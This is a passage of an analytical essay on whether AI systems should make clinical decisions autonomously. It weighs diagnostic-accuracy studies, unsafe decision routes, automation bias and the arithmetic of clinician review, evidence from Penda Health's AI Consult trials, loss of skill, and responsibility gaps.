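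The model also depended on other people's work. The triage record already contained the nurse's presumptive diagnosis, and the later records contained the doctors' own assessments. The comparison with the two internists was fair because they read the same text, but the model's 81.6 percent at admission was partly due to the emergency team's work. Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, makes a similar point in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026). He says the models are good at using information that a physician has put together, or at collecting it from a patient in conversation, but bad at much of the rest, such as examining the patient and telephoning people who know more.

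All the information was text. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge this limit and cite studies in which models reasoned less well about images and other non-text material. Rodman told KIOS that the model would probably have done worse with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield pointed out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the study does not show whether the model does worse for some patients, such as elderly people or those who speak little English. o1 misjudged 25 of the 76 patients at triage, which is probably too few errors for a useful analysis by group.

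Finally, the patients had already left the emergency department, so the model's output could not affect them. Rodman replies that the study set out to test whether the models' performance on vignettes would hold up with real clinical data, and it did. He does not claim that deploying the model would improve care. His reading seems right. The study supports the claim that a language model can match or beat internists at naming a disease from a written record, but it leaves the decisions that follow largely untested.

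### Newer models

OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, and its successors are considerably stronger. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) compared eight newer systems on 300 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, using 190 for the final evaluation. Each system wrote opinions from several specialists' viewpoints and combined them into one report. GPT-5.6 Sol came first on every component, including management and safety.

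Bokov and colleagues did not have physicians answer the same cases, so they cannot say how large AI's lead over doctors has become. A language model scored the answers after being adjusted to match physicians' ratings on the other 110 cases. The researchers also argue that an accurate diagnosis is not enough for a good second opinion, which must also get the facts of the case right and propose safe, practical steps.

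Some newer systems can also search a patient's record and use software tools. Sivanathan and colleagues describe one that outperformed physicians on a subset of more than 500 emergency cases. It also had help, because the patient's history came from discharge summaries, which doctors write after they have made a diagnosis. The best current models probably have a larger advantage at diagnosis from text than o1 had. The objections about missing information and live care still apply to them, because a stronger model does not change what the test measured.

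### Choosing and paying for tests

Microsoft's 2025 work on sequential diagnosis gave the system less help than a complete case provides. The researchers turned 304 cases from the same journal into a kind of interview. The system starts with a short summary, perhaps only that a young woman has a swollen throat and a fever. It can then ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis. A second language model has the full case and reveals a finding only on request. Each test adds its price to a running total, so the results measure both accuracy and cost.

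Microsoft's system directed OpenAI's o3 model to act as a panel of doctors with different jobs, including one who watched the costs. The company reported that the system was about 80 percent accurate and spent less on tests than a group of practising physicians, who were 20 percent accurate. The physicians could not use search engines or other outside help, which is a severe handicap on cases that the journal selected for their difficulty. A generalist with such a patient would look things up and call a specialist.

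The design is closer to clinical work than a finished vignette because the system has to decide what to find out. But dollar cost is a poor measure of harm. A brain biopsy and a scan might cost similar amounts, but only the biopsy can cause a stroke. The simulation also doesn't account for time, so a patient with a serious infection gets no worse while the system orders one test after another. Every case ends in a real, usually rare disease, which rewards a system for continuing to search. In an ordinary clinic, the same habit would lead to many unnecessary tests.

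Brodeur himself gave a similar warning about the *Science* study. He told eWeek that a model might name the right disease but also suggest unnecessary tests that could harm the patient (*OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*).

### Right diagnoses by unsafe routes

A patient can come to harm before anyone reaches the right diagnosis. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI systems would put patients at risk on the way to a diagnosis in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*. They replayed real hospital admissions in stages. At each stage, the system received the test results available by then and had to give a diagnosis, order tests, choose treatments and say where the patient should go next. Raters scored the potential harm of every decision from 0 (none) to 3 (severe), using only the evidence available at that stage. A score of 2 or more counted as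 potentially unsafe.

An AI judge rated all the decisions. Because it might misjudge harm, people with clinical backgrounds also rated a sample of 300 complete runs, with three raters per run, and senior physicians settled the largest disagreements. The AI judge called 50 percent of decisions potentially unsafe, while the clinicians' figure was 23.5 percent. Bokov and colleagues' safety scores therefore deserve some caution, since they also came from an AI judge.

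These are the clinician-corrected results for runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis:

| Source of cases | Share with a potentially unsafe decision on the way | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiology department, Chinese teaching hospital | 55.2% | 42.9–66.9% |
| Emergency cardiology admissions, US hospital | 76.2% | 59.5–87.5% |
| Published cases from several specialties | 39.6% | 25.8–55.3% |

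The US figure comes only from weaker systems that the researchers could run themselves, because data rules prohibited using commercial models on the US records. On the Chinese admissions, GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis 91.6 percent of the time, but it made at least one potentially unsafe decision in 35.2 percent of the runs with an acceptable diagnosis. It therefore reached an acceptable diagnosis without a potentially unsafe decision in about 59 of every 100 admissions (0.916 × 0.648).

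The most common fault was leaving out something urgent, at 42 percent of the failures in the Chinese cases. For example, a system might correctly diagnose a heart attack at discharge but not have ordered an anti-clotting drug on the first day. Settling on a diagnosis too early accounted for another 15 percent. M3 Global Research reports that Rao and colleagues, in a separate 2026 study in *JAMA Network Open*, also found that models tended to settle too early when several diagnoses were possible.

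Part of the high total is simple accumulation. If each decision has a probability $h$ of being potentially unsafe, and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one in $n$ decisions is

$$1 - (1-h)^n.$$

With $h = 0.2$ and four decisions before the final one, roughly the average in the Chinese cases, the accumulated risk is already 59 percent. A hospital would face this risk if it let a system manage whole admissions, but only $h$ if it used the system for a single decision.

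Chen and colleagues rated seven AI systems but no physicians, so their results do not show that doctors would be safer. Doctors also forget drugs and discharge people too early. The clinicians often disagreed about what counted as harmful. When ten of them rated the same 50 errors in a pilot, they agreed only slightly more often than chance on whether the potential harm was at least moderate. But the study does undermine one step in the argument from accuracy, because a system's rate of correct diagnoses is a poor guide to the safety of its decisions. Gemma-3-27B, one of the weaker systems, reached an acceptable diagnosis more often than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, yet a larger share of its correct runs contained a potentially unsafe decision.

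Results from a benchmark called NOHARM are similar for single recommendations. The benchmark covers 4,249 possible management steps in real cases that primary care doctors had referred to specialists. Sivanathan and colleagues found that models gave advice with the potential for severe harm in up to 22.2 percent of cases, and that 76.6 percent of all errors were omissions. These figures are worrying for a system that would act on its own advice. However, the best models in the study gave safer advice than generalist physicians, so the benchmark also offers some support for the wide view.

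### When the patient's story is incomplete

Sivanathan and colleagues argued against autonomy in July 2026, but only for triage without a clinician. They excluded tools that advise clinicians. Eight of the thirteen authors work at the company Atman Labs, and the paper declares no conflict of interest.

The main example is a 41-year-old woman who tells a triage program that she has had a headache since yesterday. She doesn't mention that the pain peaked within seconds as she lifted a suitcase, and the program doesn't ask. A sudden, severe headache can mean bleeding around the brain, which is often fatal without treatment. The program suggests tension headache or migraine and recommends routine follow-up. Every sentence in its answer might be reasonable given the facts it received.

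A test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations suggests that models often decide even when they have too little information. Given complete histories, the models were 97.5 percent accurate. When the histories contained only a fifth of the information, the models should have declined to decide much more often, but they did so in only 13.8 percent of cases, up from 5.2 percent. Their lists of possible diagnoses did not get longer either.

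Sivanathan and colleagues attribute this weakness to training. They argue that learning to predict the most probable next words does not in itself teach a model to treat a missed brain haemorrhage as worse than an unnecessary scan. This seems to overstate the limits of models, because developers also train them for other goals and a hospital can require them to ask certain questions. The paper cites a study of 13,917 people in which AI agents that conducted a systematic interview before diagnosing did better than ones that let the user lead. Their lists of diagnoses were also more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations. The weakness therefore looks more like a problem of design and testing than a permanent limit, and the paper's title says only that the models are "not yet safe".

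Its criticism of how researchers choose patients is more convincing. One autonomous telemedicine system's leading diagnosis agreed with the clinician's in 96.3 percent of the 1,094 encounters where the system's confidence passed a threshold, and in 87.0 percent of the rest. Using a threshold is sensible because a hospital could send the uncertain cases to a doctor. But the researchers had also restricted the study to encounters about a single problem with a fairly definite diagnosis, and in live care nobody can be sure at the start that a patient belongs in that group. The 96.3 percent also measures only agreement with clinicians, not whether the diagnoses were correct.

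### Whether the more accurate judge should decide

Even a large lead in accuracy helps a patient only if it changes what happens to him. In the *Science* study, o1 led the better internist by about 12 points at triage and 3 points at admission. If those figures held in live care, most of the benefit would come from knowing the diagnosis a few hours sooner. This could save the life of someone with a serious infection but would hardly matter for someone with a slow-growing cancer.

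The lead is also a net figure. Let $g$ be the share of patients for whom the system is right and the clinician wrong, and $l$ the share for whom the clinician is right and the system wrong. The difference in accuracy is $g - l$. If $B$ is the average benefit to a patient in the first group and $H$ the average harm to one in the second, the effect of handing over the decision is

$$gB - lH.$$

A 12-point lead could mean that 12 patients in 100 gain and none lose, or that 30 gain and 18 lose. In the second case, the change does more harm than good if the average loss is more than 1.7 times as large as the average gain. The *Science* study found such losses when it compared two models on 70 published cases. Although o1-preview was clearly stronger than GPT-4 overall, it did better on 17 cases and worse on 5.

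Only trials with real patients can measure $B$ and $H$, and few exist. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a review that covered 4,609 studies of language models in medicine up to late 2025 and found 19 prospective randomised trials with real-world data. Arjun Manrai, another senior author of the *Science* study, said in *“Thinking” AI Outperforms Human Doctors on Real-Life Data* that his results do "not mean AI will necessarily improve care" and called for such trials.

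Misdiagnosis harms patients now, so supporters of autonomy can object to waiting for trials. This harm is a good reason to run the trials quickly and to give clinicians access to the system's opinion in the meantime, but it doesn't show that the system should decide. If a clinician considers the system's judgement and can tell when it is wrong, patients get the gains in $g$ without the losses in $l$, which is better than letting either decide alone. Trials of clinicians and systems together have had mixed results on whether clinicians can tell. If they mostly can't, the argument for letting the more accurate of the two decide becomes much stronger.

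Rodman prefers this kind of role. He told Narang that the most obvious use of the technology is to detect when a doctor may be going in the wrong direction and warn her early. Rodman is both a doctor and a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind, so he has competing interests.

The argument from accuracy is strongest when the alternative is worse than a good doctor with time to think. At three in the morning, a small hospital may have one junior doctor for sixty patients, and the choice may be between the system's judgement and a five-hour wait. A system could deserve authority over some decisions there even if it were no better than a specialist. The hospital would need to know how well the system makes those particular decisions, such as whether to start antibiotics for a suspected bloodstream infection, and how many patients each kind of mistake would harm, but a score for naming diseases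 doesn't show either.

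## Whether a clinician's review catches the system's errors

If clinicians could tell when a system was wrong, a hospital could use the system's judgement without handing over the decision. The advisory role and supervised action both depend on this ability. A Utah pilot of automatic prescription renewals also relied on it at first, when physicians reviewed the system's decisions.

A reviewer can show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when their own judgement or the evidence should have led them to reject it. They can also reject good advice, perhaps because it contradicts their first impression or because recent warnings were false alarms.

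Automation bias predates language models. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in the care of infectious diseases, cites a study of computer-read electrocardiograms. Clinicians accepted a wrong computer diagnosis of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases, and in 10 percent this led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm and clotting. They presumably caught the other three-quarters of the errors, but whether review lowers the total number of mistakes also depends on how often reviewers overrule correct answers.

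### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a system is wrong in a share $e$ of cases. The reviewer corrects a share $d$ of its errors and wrongly overturns a share $f$ of its right answers. The final error rate is

$$e(1-d) + (1-e)f,$$

where $e(1-d)$ is the errors she misses and $(1-e)f$ the errors she adds. The table shows what happens to 1,000 answers if she corrects half of the errors and overturns 5 percent of the right answers. These numbers are invented.

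| | System wrong in 10% of cases | System wrong in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 100 | 50 |
| Errors the reviewer misses | 50 | 25 |
| Right answers she overturns | 45 | 47.5 |
| Errors after review | 95 (9.5%) | 72.5 (7.25%) |

The same reviewer slightly improves the worse system and makes the better one considerably worse. Review lowers the error rate when the errors she corrects outnumber the ones she adds, so when $ed > (1-e)f$. Solving for $e$ gives

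$$e > \frac{f}{d+f}.$$

With these numbers the threshold is $0.05/0.55$, or about 9.1 percent. If the system is wrong less often than that, this reviewer introduces more errors than she corrects. She would have to overrule the system more selectively to reduce the total number of errors.

The calculation assumes that every answer is either right or wrong, that a correction always produces the right answer, and that overturning a right answer always produces a wrong one. It also assumes that $d$ and $f$ stay the same when the system improves, which is doubtful. A doctor who has seen 200 good answers in a row may check the next one less carefully, which lowers $d$. She may also overrule fewer right answers, which lowers $f$. The errors that remain in a very good system are probably also harder to spot.

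The most important assumption is that all errors are equally harmful. Suppose five of the better system's 50 errors are prescriptions that could kill the patient. If the reviewer catches all five, and most of the errors she adds are minor, such as a needless blood test, patients are better off with her review even though errors rise from 50 to 72.5. A hospital therefore needs to know which errors its clinicians catch as well as how many.

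The formula compares a system with clinician review to the same system without it, which is the choice between supervised and autonomous action. A hospital deciding whether to introduce an advisory system needs to compare clinicians who have its advice with clinicians working alone. Doctors with the advice can be more accurate than doctors without it, even if they are less accurate than the system would be without their review.

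### Trials with written cases

Researchers became concerned about this problem after an early GPT-4 trial in late 2023. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 25 randomly chosen American physicians GPT-4 alongside their usual resources, such as UpToDate and Google. Another 25 had only the usual resources. Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases. Raters who did not know which group each physician was in scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

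The doctors' median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it. The estimated difference was 2 points (95 percent confidence interval −4 to 8), so the doctors got little or no benefit from GPT-4. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent, although this figure comes from only three runs through the cases.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that the trial did not measure why. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first idea. They may also have asked poor questions, since 29 of the 50 used language models less than once a month or had hardly ever tried one, whereas GPT-4 working alone received a prompt that the researchers had refined over several attempts. The model is now outdated and doctors have more experience with such systems, but the trial showed that access to a good system is not enough.

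Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tried to solve the problem by improving the workflow. They instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyse each case, compare its analysis with the doctor's, and summarise where the two agreed and disagreed. Seventy American physicians completed 254 cases from the same set of vignettes that Goh's team used. Some saw the AI's analysis first, while others wrote down their own answers before seeing it.

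| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| The AI alone | 87% |

The doctors improved with both workflows, but the 75 percent is the second group's score on their own first answers, so part of their 7-point gain may come from thinking about the case twice. More importantly, a doctor who copied all of the AI's mostly good advice would have scored about 87 percent, so a high score here does not show that doctors can recognise bad advice.

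Testing whether clinicians catch a system's errors requires giving them some wrong advice. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for such a trial, with physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of them were offered the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the vignettes. About 70 percent of participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

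Physicians given unchanged advice scored 84.9 percent, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole difference came from the three altered vignettes, the average loss on each was about 28 points. Training evidently did not fully protect the physicians, even though using the AI was optional. Because the advice was wrong in half the cases, they also had more reason to be suspicious than they would with a system that is rarely wrong.

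But no group in this trial worked without AI, so some of the 14 points may reflect the loss of useful help rather than automation bias, in which doctors give up a better judgement of their own. Other evidence suggests that wrong advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect advice pushed accuracy below the unaided level. The review also reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often. This is a concern because doctors often consult such tools about fields other than their own, as the *JAMA* analysis of OpenEvidence found.

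In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw the answer chosen by a retrieval system called CORA and the passages it cited. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. Because the study recorded the doctors' initial answers, it can
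distinguish cases where a doctor switched from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing CORA's from cases where CORA failed to correct a doctor who was already wrong. CORA used Llama-4 Scout, a model that a clinic can run on its own computers.

The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. In 17 of the 48 cases where the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong, the doctor switched to a wrong answer.

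The published counts are detailed enough to work out how the doctors would rate as reviewers:

| | Doctor's final answer right | Doctor's final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right (644 cases) | 577 | 67 |
| CORA wrong (92 cases) | 31 | 61 |

CORA was wrong in 92 cases, or 12.5 percent. The doctors ended with the right answer in 31 of those cases, so $d$ is about 34 percent. They ended with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases that CORA got right, so $f$ is about 10 percent. Their final error rate was 17.4 percent, almost 12 points lower than without the system but about 5 points higher than CORA's own. With these values of $d$ and $f$, review would reduce errors only if the system were wrong more than about 24 percent of the time.

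These values of $d$ and $f$ are only a rough guide to hospital practice. The doctors answered exam-style questions, with no patient to examine and no colleague to ask. They had also already committed to an answer, which may have made them more reluctant to accept CORA's. Dermatologists who can look at the rash might be better at judging when to overrule a system.

Doctors abandoned correct answers far more often when CORA's citations seemed to support its wrong answer. When none of the cited passages seemed to support the wrong answer, doctors who had been right kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one passage did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations at random, so wrong answers that are plausible for other reasons may also attract plausible citations. Still, the result weakens the argument that a clinician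 can catch errors by checking the sources, since these doctors had just read the sources with the relevant sentences highlighted.

Similar results are common outside medicine. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from many fields, found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to help when the person was the better judge and to hurt when the AI was. This makes sense, because someone who knows the subject better than the program can also judge better when to trust it. The experiments predate the current models, but if the pattern holds, doctors will find it harder to add anything by reviewing the answers of systems that outperform them.

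### Review in live care

Most randomised trials of language models in diagnosis have used fixed written cases, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) notes. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of all kinds of AI, found that few systems had been put into use with clinicians and evaluated for their effect on care. The largest body of evidence on language models comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship.

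Penda's tool, AI Consult, checks the clinician's work instead of answering her questions. Whenever she finishes part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, GPT-4o reviews what she has written so far. A green tick means it found no problem. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern that she can open or ignore, and a red alert marks a serious one that she must acknowledge before continuing. The alert gives a reason and suggests an action, but she still makes the decision.

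Michigan Public (2026) describes one visit in which the tool seems to have helped. A clinical officer named Njeri was seeing an infant when she heard a whoosh through her stethoscope, a possible sign of a heart defect. She credits the tool with the finding and says that on any other day she would have missed it and sent the child home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool at 15 clinics. Independent physicians who read the records found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors in the group with AI. The tool's use avoided one diagnostic error in about every 18 visits and one treatment error in about every 14. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 percent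 in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Some of the study's authors work for OpenAI, which makes the model. The physicians also judged the care from the written record, and a tool that prompts clinicians for missing details will improve the record even when the treatment stays the same. Part of the reduction in errors may therefore come from more complete notes rather than better treatment.

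*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial of the tool, run by researchers from the Kenya Medical Research Institute and other institutions together with Penda staff. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and analysed data from 9,347 patients. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 whose clinicians did not (2.0 percent).

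After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure with the tool were 0.77 times those without it. Before adjustment, failure was more common with the tool, probably because the two groups drew patients from the clinics in different proportions. One clinic supplied 23 percent of the patients in the AI group but only 9 percent of the others. The 95 percent confidence interval for the adjusted ratio runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the difference could be due to chance. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

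Seventeen patients in the control group and 14 in the AI group died or were admitted to hospital, far too few to detect an effect. A trial might need more than 100,000 patients to detect one. The experts rated diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate more often in the AI group. But correct use of antibiotics for fever didn't improve significantly, and neither did the diagnosis or treatment of high blood pressure.

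The trial's most useful evidence about review comes from 1,000 red alerts that an expert panel examined. The panel considered the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918 cases and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged the clinicians' response unjustified in 716 cases.

The panel judged 716 of the 1,000 responses unjustified. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 195 cases, so at least 521 of the unjustified responses involved a clinician who did not. The panel rated the advice as neutral or worse in at most 82 of those. This leaves at least 439 alerts in which a clinician set aside some or all of the good advice without a reason the panel considered sufficient. Some clinicians may have had a reason that the record did not show, such as a patient who could not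 pay for a test. Even so, rejecting good advice was clearly a larger problem at Penda than accepting bad advice.

This may partly explain why patients did not measurably benefit. Another reason is that about 98 percent of patients avoided treatment failure without the tool, which left little room for improvement. The trial also excluded patients who needed immediate emergency treatment. Patients on a hospital ward are sicker, and a missed diagnosis can kill within hours, so the same advice might save more lives or do more harm there.

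Hospital trials have begun, but they mostly measure what clinicians do. Clinical Trials Arena reports a trial of a language model from the company Clariyon in two emergency departments of the University of California, San Diego. The system gave 66 physicians feedback on their care of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, to improve compliance with the rules for treating severe sepsis. The outlet describes the results as promising. Better compliance may well save lives if it gets antibiotics to patients sooner, but a trial would have to count deaths or complications to show a benefit, because a doctor can follow every rule for a patient who turns out not to have sepsis.

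A planned trial in intensive care comes closer to measuring harm, because its main outcome is a combined measure of medical errors. The MetroWest Artificial Intelligence Research Workgroup's *Prospective Evaluation of a Point-of-Care Artificial Intelligence Model in Critical Care Outcomes* is designed to randomise 1,000 patients at community hospitals in the United States. The registry lists it as not yet recruiting.

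### Changing how the clinician and the system work together

A common proposal is that clinicians write down their own judgement before they see the system's. This should protect them from adopting a wrong answer before they have thought about the case. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, however, overall scores did not differ significantly between doctors who saw the AI's answer first and those who gave their own first, and doctors who saw the AI's first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. This would be expected when the AI is better than the doctors, because those who start from its answer stay closer to it. The trial did not plant any errors in the AI's answers, so it cannot show how much writing down a judgement first protects doctors when the AI is wrong.

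Chanda's doctors all committed to an answer before seeing CORA's, and they still abandoned a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases in which they had been right and CORA was wrong. Committing first is not enough if the doctor then has to settle the disagreement alone, but it leaves a record of the disagreement that the hospital can use. In Chanda's data, the doctor and CORA were both wrong at first in 44 of 736 cases, or 6 percent. If the hospital had sent every disagreement to a third person who always found the right answer, the error rate would have been 6 percent at most, less than half of CORA's own. A real colleague would make some mistakes and would have to review about a third of all cases, but for decisions such as starting chemotherapy, that might be worth the extra work.

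The benefit of two opinions disappears if one influences the other. Everett and colleagues told GPT-4 to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answer, but both were in the same input, and the transcripts suggested that GPT-4 often followed the doctor's answer anyway. A hospital can prevent this fairly easily by withholding the doctor's answer until the model has produced its own.

The timing also matters for the clinician. Penda first considered running its checks when the patient was about to leave for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and taking it back was awkward. The clinician should therefore enter her judgement in the record before she tells the patient, so that she can still change it without embarrassment.

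Another proposal is to show clinicians how uncertain each answer is, so that they can focus on the cases that need attention. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial with deliberate errors. In it, 72 AI-trained physicians received six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations were wrong. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a traffic light and an accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

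This is the best evidence so far that a simple change to the screen can improve review. The size of the benefit in practice is uncertain because the researchers inserted the errors themselves. Other models can probably recognise an error that ChatGPT would not normally make, but they are less likely to recognise one it makes on its own, because models trained on similar texts tend to share mistakes. The light might then be green, giving the doctor even less reason to doubt the answer. A hospital should therefore test the warning on errors the system makes on its own.

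Adding explanations seems less promising than adding a rating. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. CORA's citations may have had a similar effect, because a relevant passage made a wrong answer look well supported.

In a third approach, the system criticises the clinician's plan instead of proposing one, as AI Consult does. The clinician has to think about every patient herself, and if the system misses a problem, the patient gets the care he would have received without the system. This design is therefore safer than one in which an unnoticed error becomes an order. Korom and colleagues found no case in Penda's safety reports where AI Consult's advice had actively caused harm.

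The system can help only if the clinician acts on what it flags. In a hypothetical case where it flags 80 percent of serious mistakes and she responds properly to 30 percent of those flags, it prevents 24 percent of the mistakes. The panel's judgement of Penda's red alerts suggests that clinicians' responses are weaker than the system's detection of mistakes. An earlier version of the tool gave feedback only when clinicians asked for it. They used it in about 60 percent of visits and often ignored advice that was correct.

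More alerts do not solve this. When Penda's developers set the threshold too low, for example by issuing red alerts for small gaps in the patient's history, clinicians could begin to ignore the alerts, so the developers made the rule more lenient. They also found that staff needed active encouragement to use the tool, and its effect grew after an initial period in which Penda introduced that encouragement. A hospital that buys the software without tuning the alerts and encouraging staff to use it should probably expect a smaller effect.

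### Loss of skill

A reviewer can catch errors only if she knows enough to recognise them. If she stops practising a skill because the system does the work, she may gradually lose the ability to check the system's work. For the invented reviewer at the start of this section, review lowered the error rate from 10 to 9.5 percent. If $d$ falls from 50 to 30 percent over several years and $f$ stays at 5 percent, the error rate after review becomes 11.5 percent, which is higher than it would be without review. The hospital would still be paying for the review, and its records would still show a doctor's approval on every order.

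The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. In 2025 Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published a study of four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen. They looked only at examinations done without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4 percent afterwards.

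A fall of 6 percentage points would matter to patients, but the study was not randomised, so the AI may not have caused the whole decline. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or the doctors may have been busier in the second.

It is also uncertain how far the result applies to question answering. Finding an adenoma requires constant visual attention, and a doctor who gets used to markings on the screen may search less actively without them. A doctor who asks a system about a drug interaction twice a day still takes histories, examines patients and makes most of her diagnoses herself, so she keeps practising those skills. The comparison is closer for a system that proposes a diagnosis for every patient on admission, because the doctor might then rarely have to make her own.

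Trainees are a separate concern because they may never acquire the skill. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that students who use language models as answer machines may not learn to list possible diagnoses or revise the list when new findings arrive. The concern is plausible, but the warnings come partly from opinion pieces and surveys rather than tests of trainees' abilities.

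Some evidence points the other way. In the study by Korom and colleagues, the share of visits with an initial red alert fell from 45 to 35 percent among clinicians who used AI Consult. They seem to have learned to avoid the problems it flagged. But a missing temperature or blood pressure was enough to trigger a red alert, so they may have learned to complete the record rather than to diagnose better. Even so, measuring a child's temperature is better care. The clinicians also still had the tool when the researchers measured the decline, so it does not show how well they would work without the tool.

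A hospital can measure the loss directly by testing its clinicians every few months on two sets of cases, one that they solve without the system and one in which some of the system's answers are wrong. From the results, it could calculate its own values of $d$ and $f$ and identify which kinds of error its clinicians no longer catch.

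## Who answers for the decision and whose values it follows

If a hospital's tests showed that its clinicians added as many errors as they removed, the case for leaving decisions to them would need reasons other than accuracy. One reason is that a patient needs someone who will answer for the treatment. Another is that choosing a treatment means weighing harms against benefits by the patient's values, which medical evidence does not supply. *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility* (Debrabander and Mertes, 2021) lists responsibility and autonomy among the concerns that have received special attention in the debate over clinical decision support.

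### Answering to the patient

An autonomous system might prescribe an anticoagulant to the man with atrial fibrillation and a recently bleeding ulcer because the record of his bleed is at another hospital. If he bleeds again, he may ask who made the decision. His doctor never saw the prescription, and the committee that approved the system never considered his case. The developers could not have predicted this output, because they trained the model instead of writing its rules. We usually blame people only for what they could foresee and control, and everyone here can claim they could do neither. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004 for machines that learn.

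A hospital can assign responsibility unfairly. Suppose its policy makes one doctor responsible for reviewing the system's orders, and 240 arrive during her eight-hour shift. Even if she does nothing else, she has two minutes for each, which is too little to call another hospital about a patient's old bleed. Automation bias makes her even more likely to miss a bad order. If the patient bleeds again because of an order she approved, she is held responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in her position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

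KevinMD (2026) describes a similar arrangement for medical notes, in which the model generates the reasoning, the vendor disclaims responsibility, and the clinician signs. Her signature makes her formally answerable, but she deserves blame only if she had the time, information and authority to decide otherwise. California enacted a law in 2026 that requires health facilities to ensure that clinicians retain independent judgement when they use clinical AI, according to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026). The law would do little for the doctor with 240 orders if the hospital could comply by writing a policy without reducing her workload.

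Supporters of the wide view can reply that someone can be answerable without having decided the individual case. If a laboratory machine reports the wrong potassium level, the hospital answers for it even though nobody chose the number. The AMA's governance framework of 13 October 2026 takes a similar approach, assigning accountability according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm (Kallur, *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*). In the man's case, the hospital switched the system on without connecting it to other hospitals' records. The maker may have known from testing that the system prescribed too readily when the history was incomplete. Either could have prevented the bleed, but the doctor on duty could not.

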